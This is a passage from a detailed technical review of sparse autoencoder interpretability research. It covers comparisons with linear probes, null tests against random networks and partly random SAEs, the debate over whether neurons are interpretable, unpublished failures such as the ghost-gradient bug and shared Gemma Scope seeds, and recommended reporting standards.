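The remaining measures are better at detecting large differences between SAEs than small ones. When Chanin compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at two L0 values, the measures broadly agreed on the order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, the correlation was only 0.08. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the differences among those four from random variation between training runs, and four of the seven were measures of reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction, which they care about only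 indirectly, more precisely than most of the properties they want. SAEs with partly random weights also do surprisingly well on some of these tests.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have been most useful for finding things researchers weren't looking for. While preparing the harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, and all of the questions were in the harmless class, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. These fixes probably helped the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

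Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, another latent fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but were clearly ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label for 25 percent of them.

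That grammar latent was more accurate than a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels, but only on the sentences where those labels were wrong. A classifier that had learned the labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, so the test favours any method that fits the labels less closely. Across all the relabelled sentences, the methods were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right.

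Several researchers conclude that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and others on discovery, advise starting with a supervised probe when the target is known and considering an SAE when a reusable list of concepts would help with many questions. This is to be expected, because a probe trained on labels for a concept can search every direction for the one that fits them best. An SAE offers only a fixed list of directions, learned without reference to the question, and its reconstruction loses some information. However, an SAE can still be used when there are no labels to train a probe.

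There is strong evidence that simpler methods work better than SAEs when the concept is already known. They did better at probing on 113 datasets, at detecting harmful intent, and at steering and editing in several models. Karvonen and others reported an apparent exception in 2024. When labelled data was scarce, deleting SAE latents worked better than rival methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (short codes for text patterns). Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case because the concept is simple enough that an SAE is likely to have a latent for it.

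The evidence for the second half is weaker. An SAE prompted Kantamneni and colleagues to look for faults in both of their datasets, but it wasn't essential, since they found the same faults with ordinary logistic regression. They ran the classifier for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to an SAE in a separate exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden objective.

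Researchers also found all three dataset faults by comparing two labelled classes, though nobody had labelled the unexpected difference between them. An SAE has an advantage over a single probe here, because it can list many separate differences, each with a ready-made description on Neuronpedia, while the probe mixes them into one direction. The SAE doesn't have to come from the model you care about. Smith and colleagues suggest using Gemma's SAEs to check data before training a larger model on it.

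Some useful tasks fit neither category. Marks expects only about 35 percent of the value of interpretability to come from discovering unforeseen problems, and more to come from cases where people can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that separate a model saying what it believes from a model saying what its user believes. Another commenter doubted that this would matter much in practice, since people could put the effort into creating the data instead of into interpretability. The biographies task was meant to test such a case, but deleting words was enough to solve it.

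## Tests against random networks, random dictionaries and single neurons

Methods that use labelled data are a demanding baseline for an SAE. A simpler one is something that has learned nothing. If an SAE trained on a network with random weights scores as well as one trained on a real language model, the score can't be evidence that SAEs find what the model has learned. Statisticians call this comparison a null test.

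*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a famous null test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for their number, so a few passed by chance. An SAE with 65,000 latents likewise gives a researcher 65,000 chances to find one that seems to fit a concept.

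### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each:

- the weights from before the first training step, which the makers of Pythia also published;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place;
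- as a control, the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that even the word "the" looks different every time.

All the SAEs were TopK with k = 32, and each had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. A language model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE and was then scored on the fuzzing test. The SAEs for all three kinds of random network scored about as well as those for the trained model and far better than the control. Their explained variance was also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Loss recovered is useless here because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

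These results make sense because a random network still receives real text. Every "the" starts from the same vector, and random layers preserve much of what distinguishes it from other words. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives WDz, a sum of equally few directions. Heap and colleagues showed in a small example that this sparse structure can also survive a random MLP with a ReLU. They left open whether random layers only preserve the structure or add to it.

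An SAE can therefore find latents in a random network that fire on only one word. Such latents are easy to describe and do well at fuzzing. To detect them, the group calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers, so latents in later layers were less tied to single words, while in the random networks it stayed low.

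A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarized replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as accepting the results but attributing them partly to the scoring method. The commenter wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

The claim narrowed over time. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, the January 2025 version, reported that the findings held across model sizes and layers. The ICLR 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores "in many settings" and draws a conclusion about high aggregate scores. The entropy results support the narrower claim because they show that SAEs respond to training in a way that the average score does not capture.

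### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and tested the SAE itself. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each data point. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data in both dictionary size and sparsity. They counted a direction as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

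When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although these three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance. In a second version of the test, the most common features occurred in 6 percent of data points and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent.

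Counting every feature equally makes the second result look worse than it is. The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent account for about 55 percent of all activity, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. TopK may therefore have found nearly all the features that appear in a typical data point, but the other three SAEs still missed about half of them, in data that matched their settings.

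### Is recovery possible from 100 numbers?

Any 100 of these random directions are linearly independent, so two different sets of 20 can't produce the same activation. In principle, then, the 20 active features can be identified from the activation, but there are about 10⁵² ways to choose 20 features from 3,200, which is too many to check.

Faster methods need more than 100 numbers. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a rule of thumb for random directions. To find the k active features among N possible ones by minimising an L1 penalty, you need roughly

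n > 2k ln(N/n)

numbers. Here the right-hand side is 2 × 20 × ln 32, or about 139, so this method would often choose wrong features even if someone gave it the true directions.

An SAE's encoder has to identify the active features in a single step, which is harder still. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and the encoder weights equal the true directions. For an absent feature, interference from the 20 active ones has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then score above 1, but only about 10 of the 20 active ones will, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

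TopK's 99.9 percent nevertheless shows that an SAE can learn the directions from this data, so an impossible task can't explain why the other designs failed. Training averages over many data points, so it can find the right directions even if the encoder often misjudges which are active. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions. On Gemma, however, TopK had no such advantage over its randomised versions.

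Whether 71 percent is good reconstruction is also debatable. The data contains no noise, so the true features at the right strengths would explain all of it. Even random directions could explain more than 71 percent of the variance with a slower search. The best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of 0.35 with a given vector in 100 dimensions, which accounts for about 12 percent of the vector's squared length. Repeating this fit on the remainder, for 20 fits in total, would explain roughly 90 percent of the variance without a single true feature. Reconstruction is therefore a weak test of recovery for any SAE in this setting.

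The group also tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 20 active latents, the results were:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The designs rank in the same order in both columns, so at a fixed L0, better reconstruction went with better recovery here. However, an explained variance of 0.8 sounds much better than a similarity of 0.32.

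### Partly random SAEs on Gemma and Llama

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. In one restricted version, the decoder directions were random and frozen while the encoder learned. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. In the third, the encoder weights were random and frozen, and only the thresholds and decoder learned.

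The results below are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five latents, and editing is the RAVEL score.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
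| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline did this well on all three tests. The soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder only 0.55 on editing.

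The frozen decoder's editing score is even weaker than it looks, because an edit that does nothing would average about 0.5, scoring about 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. The frozen decoder improved on that baseline by only a quarter as much as the ordinary SAE did. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53, so the handicapped SAEs' similar scores there aren't informative.

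In probing with one latent, the frozen decoder kept 87 percent of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. But its encoder was free to learn, and both probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder's output, so the frozen encoder is the better null for these two tests. It did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7. On probing it still kept 62 percent of the advantage, even though random weights decided what each latent responds to. With so many latents to choose from, finding one that roughly tracks a concept is weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

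The word "match" is too strong. Across both models, the ordinary SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, significantly better one-latent probing in 21 and significantly better editing in 20. With only three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good.

### What a nearly fixed direction can learn

The soft-frozen SAE did best on editing, so it matters how random its directions really are. Let r be a latent's random start and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. At the limit, the latent's decoder direction is

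d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The fixed part contributes 0.8², or 64 percent, of the squared length, and the remaining 36 percent can point anywhere in the other 2,303 dimensions. Training can therefore give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the odds of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent are below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a cosine of 0.8 with the feature, but a latent can always reach a cosine of 0.6, and the contributions of many such latents can add up. Suppose 100 active latents of strength 1 each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same direction. Their learned parts add up to a length of 60, while their random parts, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, add up to only about 8. Nobody has shown that this happens in Gemma, but it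 is one way an SAE could reconstruct and edit well without any single latent matching a feature.

The group also tried tighter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

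The bottom row uses the same kind of random start as the others, which is why its scores differ from those of the frozen decoder in the earlier table. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing changed between 0.80 and 0.95. But freeing a tenth of the squared length closed three quarters of the editing gap between the frozen SAE and the ordinary one. This suggests that editing depends on what the directions learn, but that they need to learn only a little. One-latent probing shows no such gain, which again makes it the least informative of these tests.

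The group chose 0.8 because ordinary decoder directions also move slowly at first. After a tenth of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their initial values. Similarly, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power was limited, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between the decoders of two runs with different seeds was within 1.5 percent of that between random dictionaries.

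Finished SAEs can't generally be this close to their starting directions, though. If two runs with different seeds each produced a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the same feature, those latents would have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. Gerasimov and colleagues, using SAEs with 16,384 latents at the same Gemma layer, found that only 1 percent of latents failed to reappear reliably at a cosine of 0.7. Ordinary training must therefore have moved most of those directions much further.

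Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves. They recommend publishing the three handicapped versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. This would require three extra training runs, which took about 12 hours each on one graphics card in their experiments.

### The original case against neurons

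Null tests give reason to doubt the evidence for SAEs. In autumn 2026, several researchers also questioned the need for SAEs, arguing that neurons are much easier to interpret than people had thought.

The belief that neurons are hard to interpret came largely from small models. According to Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of Bricken and colleagues' work, most of the properties that the SAE's latents picked out, such as DNA sequences and Hebrew text, couldn't be seen by looking at any single neuron. On that project's 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't suggest any explanation. Other studies had more mixed results. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers used combinations of neurons to represent many features in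 superposition, but middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to higher-level context.

The first section gave one way neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds another. A network could give every feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

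### Goodfire's claims

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence, including some of Cammarata's own. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model, InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable at the time. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret.

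The essay also predicts that a network short of neurons will group related things together, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that it will pack in unrelated things that seldom occur together. Cammarata reports seeing this grouping of related things in versions of the image model that differed in size by a factor of 300. Older image models may be less neatly organized. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain AlexNet less completely and less clearly than principal components do. This could still fit Cammarata's view that old architectures cause much of the disorder.

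Neurons in recent language models are slightly different from the ReLU neurons described earlier. In Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are two sets of input weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can push the residual stream along its output vector or against it. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and treats them separately. In preliminary checks on Qwen3 32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The essay warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations you count and on what you regard as one job.

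In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the 92.2 percent of expert neurons with the weakest activations, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss is around 2, that means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 6 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons based on experiments. These descriptions distinguished text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

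A harder test used the descriptions to guess a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these guesses for a deleted neuron's activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is better evidence than the 95 percent figure because it tests the neuron's effect on the model and doesn't rely on a comparison with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

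### How far this applies to small models

A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep active on a token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

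In the smallest model, that is nearly 800 neurons in each of its 18 layers, while SAEs for small models usually have between ten and a few hundred active latents. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the neuron test keeps only some of the neurons in every layer at once, while the usual substitution test inserts a single SAE. Still, neurons in the small models used in most SAE research look far less sparse than Goodfire's headline figure suggests. That figure also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from 7.8 to about 18 percent.

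A sparse neuron can still have several meanings, so these numbers don't contradict the 90 percent estimate. inneratom-ai plans to test separately whether the neurons have one meaning. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another forum reply, argues that such results depend on the text researchers choose. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where neurons that look easy to interpret on ordinary text may no longer be so.

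*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is closer in size to the models in most SAE research. One neuron fires on text about the password cracker John the Ripper and on text about the apostle John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

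Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to identify what a neuron contributes. It averages how small changes in an activation affect later ones and translates the result into words. The 1 percent figure depends on how well the J-lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions in the text corrupt the average, and they propose a version that mostly discards them. Facts also remained spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

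### What would change for SAEs

Neurons need no training, don't vary with an SAE's random seed, and their contributions add up to the MLP's output with no error term. If these findings hold up, researchers would need to show that SAEs and transcoders for MLPs explain something neurons don't. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce had already shown in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. That weakens the argument for SAEs from Pythia 70M, where Marks and colleagues found that circuits needed far fewer latents than neurons.

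Labelled examples still help with known concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the text that activated them and by their outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

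Most public SAEs, however, decompose the residual stream, and clean neurons wouldn't remove superposition there. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, all writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Unless most of these neurons duplicate one another, their output vectors have to overlap heavily. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so vectors written at different depths share the same space. Attention adds more vectors. Researchers who knew what each neuron writes would know which directions to look for, but they would still have to work out which ones are present in a given activation.

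## Failures reported outside papers, and what standard reports omit

Much of what researchers know about failed SAE experiments comes from essays and forum posts, where much of the debate about neurons has also taken place. Some of these failures involve SAEs that later papers rely on.

### The ghost-gradient error

Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 small in February 2024. The announcement, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, credited the SAEs' low share of dead latents largely to ghost gradients, an artificial training signal for latents that have stopped firing. Within a day, a reader pointed out an error in the code.

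The method should treat a dead latent as if its activation were exp(y), where y is its pre-activation. The slope of exp(y) is positive even when y is negative (0.14 at y = −2), so training can push y back up. Bloom's code calculated exp(ReLU(y)) instead, which equals 1 for every negative y. Its slope there is zero, so a dead latent's encoder weights got no gradient from the method.

Yet from layer 6 onwards, the released SAEs had no dead latents. Bloom ran further tests and found that the smaller dictionary explained much of this. Earlier SAEs had about 50,000 latents, and the released ones had about 25,000. If a layer could keep only 25,000 latents alive, half of the larger dictionary would be dead and almost none of the smaller one, even though both would have the same number of working latents. Bloom had shrunk the dictionary after adding ghost gradients, and this reduction in size hid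 the error.

Bloom put two corrections at the top of the post and reported that a correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents. Further down, the post still attributes the low share of dead latents to ghost gradients. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ghost gradients did worse than resampling in its own SAEs, but became competitive when the team multiplied the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead.

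### A replication that failed at first

In the comments on Bloom's post, another researcher re-measured the SAEs for layers 1 and 7. L0 matched Bloom's figures, but the model's loss with the reconstructions was much higher. Logan Riggs traced the difference to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and the commenter had used longer ones. The two sets of results matched on passages of up to 128 tokens, but beyond that the reconstructions became much worse.

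This is a serious restriction because GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens at once. The commenter's own SAEs for Pythia 70M were also trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, but they worked on longer ones. The difference is probably due to how the models represent position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a passage, so an SAE trained on short passages has no training data from later positions. Pythia represents positions differently. The losses Bloom published for each layer therefore apply only to short passages.

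The commenter also noticed that Bloom's formula for explained variance didn't subtract the mean activation, which can inflate the result. Bloom corrected this and got nearly the same figures. Another reader objected to Bloom's description of the reconstructions as good. On Pythia's training text, a rise in loss of 0.3 is roughly the difference between the models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. GPT-2's loss was measured on different text, so the comparison is only approximate, but Bloom agreed that the scores were good only compared with the group's earlier SAEs.

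### The reversal on probing

Kantamneni and colleagues first reported on SAE probes in a forum post that was much more favourable than their later paper. In the post, SAE probes beat the baselines 27 percent of the time across about 60 datasets and a range of training set sizes, and 35 percent of the time when there were fewer than 34 examples. When 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, they won on more than 40 percent of datasets. The group recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to other methods.

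A few months later, the paper reported no consistent advantage. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, called the new results "substantially more negative" and explained that they had originally compared methods on noisy datasets by their best test scores, which are partly luck. If ten equally good probes have scores with independent random errors and a standard deviation of 0.01, the best one will look about 0.015 better than it is. When the group chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell when the SAE probe would win, and they concluded that their earlier wins were probably chance.

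Stronger baselines removed or shrank the other apparent advantages of SAE probes. The group thought only SAE probes could expose the faults in their datasets until Neel Nanda suggested checking with ordinary logistic regression. SAE probes that used the whole text had also looked promising before the group added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

The abstract of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions that some early promise disappeared. In the paper, the group warns that choosing by test score could mislead researchers. In the post, they write that they had been excited by such results themselves, that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that finding dataset faults was considerably easier in practice with an SAE and Neuronpedia's existing tools.

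One commenter on the post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison. The group used layer 20 for every dataset because the baselines did best there on average. If the model represents a concept in a few directions at another layer but not at layer 20, a probe restricted to a few latents would lose more performance than one that can combine thousands of weak cues. Someone replied that this favours the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

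### Google DeepMind's notes and its change of priorities

Smith and colleagues published their harmful-intent results in 2025 as a series of notes that they "didn't consider a good fit" for a paper. In the same post, which someone reading only papers would have missed, they announced that their team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

They found their own results disheartening, but not enough to change direction. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning at about the same time, and the few clear successes against good baselines were mostly in narrow settings. No single failure was decisive, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They were more concerned by the lack of successes, reasoning that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. Unpublished successes probably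 don't explain the shortage, since researchers usually have more reason to publish a success than a failure.

The team expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and did not conclude that everyone should stop working on them. They said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems, but they found it very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, which makes their main experiment weaker evidence about the quality of the SAEs.

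The notes also include inconclusive work that a paper might have left out. The team tried several ways of adapting SAEs to chat data, such as training from scratch, fine-tuning existing SAEs and resetting some latents. They found little systematic difference in how well the resulting probes worked. They also added a penalty that grows with the square of how often each latent fires. This nearly eliminated very dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse, but the team warned that it might split each uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that were no easier to interpret.

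### One random seed for all of Gemma Scope

In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models and reported positive results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team, in personal communication, that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. They concluded that the matching results probably depended on the shared seed. Their paper has included this point since its first version, in January 2025, but in one sentence of the related work section, where someone interested in matching across layers would have little reason to look.

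Two SAEs of the same size that share a seed normally start with the same latent directions in the same order. If they are trained on the residual stream at neighbouring layers, their training activations are also similar, because each layer only adds to what is already there. A given latent, such as latent 500, is therefore more likely to learn the same feature in both SAEs.

Features may still persist from one layer to the next, but matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers could come from their shared seed as well as from the model. Training these SAEs from different seeds would help separate the two causes. The same problem affects other comparisons between Gemma Scope SAEs of equal size, such as two for the same layer with different sparsity.

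### Searches for an expected latent

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues describe a failed search in enough detail for others to repeat it. Their SAE for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, trained on the Pile, had no good latent for refusal, while one trained on chat data did. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

The usual measures barely showed how poorly the Pile SAE represented the refusal direction. On chat text, it recovered 95.1 percent of the loss, compared with 96.2 percent for the chat SAE, but one latent from the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Both SAEs looked worse on raw loss, which rose by 0.50 with the Pile SAE and 0.39 with the chat SAE, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by 39 and 32 percent. The group trained only one SAE on each dataset,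 so some of the difference may come from chance. According to the list of author contributions, the project began when Robert Krzyzanowski found that a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B also needed many latents to represent the refusal direction.

In *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024), Conmy and Nanda used an SAE to decompose two existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, with one success and one failure. For anger, a single latent steered better than the original vector. The other vector was the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and the same sentence with "do not" added. The SAE had recognisable latents for "weddings", "talk" and "constantly", but a vector built only from the interpretable latents in the positive sentence worked much worse than the original.

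Conmy and Nanda then tried a vector built from the strongest latents in the positive sentence. The vector worked much better when they also included the three to five strongest latents found only in the negative sentence, but they didn't know why. If they had published only the anger experiment, readers would have had a much more favorable impression of the approach.

Other reports are specific but provide weaker evidence. The forum post *low resourced languages get jailbroken more can saes explain* reports that, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, higher activation of latent 14018 at layer 12 went with more refusals in English and fewer in Japanese. Anyone can look up this latent, but the English result has a p-value of 0.014. If the author picked the latent from 16,384, about 230 would have a p-value that low by chance.

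In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda couldn't interpret the encoder direction shared by a cluster of very rare latents. In a later informal note, Anthropic traced such a shared direction in its own SAEs to the bias it subtracts from activations before encoding. The subtraction gives weakly active neurons a constant nonzero value. An SAE can then lower a latent's activation, just as a negative bias would, by putting weights of the opposite sign on those neurons. The L1 penalty therefore pushes the encoder weights of many dying latents in the same direction. If the same thing happened in Nanda's SAE, the direction doesn't represent anything in the text.

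### No reliable count of negative results

We can't estimate how often SAEs fail from these cases, because nobody knows how many failed runs or searches went unreported. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* listed three earlier positive results and only two earlier papers that found SAEs unhelpful on practical tasks, one on geographic facts and one on unlearning. These lists did not come from a systematic search. Soon afterwards, Smith and colleagues added negative results on steering and on detecting deception.

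In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 199 records and included 138 studies. They classified the studies by the SAE's design, what researchers did with it and the language task, but not by whether the SAE succeeded. They caution that their counts don't show how common each kind of research is in the field.

### What a report should state

The cases above suggest what researchers should publish along with an SAE or a result that depends on one:

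- The random seed, and whether any SAEs in a comparison share it. Without this, readers can't interpret matches between Gemma Scope SAEs.
- The number of live latents as well as the dead share, and how many tokens the count used. Bloom's dead share improved partly because the dictionary shrank.
- L0, along with the type of text and the length of the passages used to measure it.
- The raw increase in the model's loss, next to a meaningful comparison such as a smaller model from the same family.
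- How the researchers chose their examples, latents and prompts, and what happened with the ones they left out. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B in which the improvement in F1 score was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another.
- The strongest simple alternative, with access to the same labels and text. The researchers should choose between methods without looking at the test results.
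- A random control that fits the claim, such as a random latent that is about as active, or the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent's description is correct | Selected passages that activate it | Correct predictions on unseen passages, with and without activation | Tests with near misses and counterexamples that also rule out similar latents |
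| Latents predict or diagnose something | A correlation in the training data | Accurate predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision, and checks for confounding and data leakage |
| A latent has a role in the model's mechanism | Latents that fire together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Changes to the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
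| Latents can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally careful selection for rival methods, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The early probing results would probably have counted as moderate evidence, since they used held-out data and several baselines. But methods were chosen by their test scores, which is a form of data leakage that the requirements in the last column would have been more likely to expose.

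Controlling for reconstruction error requires a small change to the usual intervention. If researchers change a latent's strength and replace the activation with the new reconstruction, they also delete whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. That deletion can affect the output by itself. To avoid this, they can add only the difference between the edited strengths f′ and the original strengths f:

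x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

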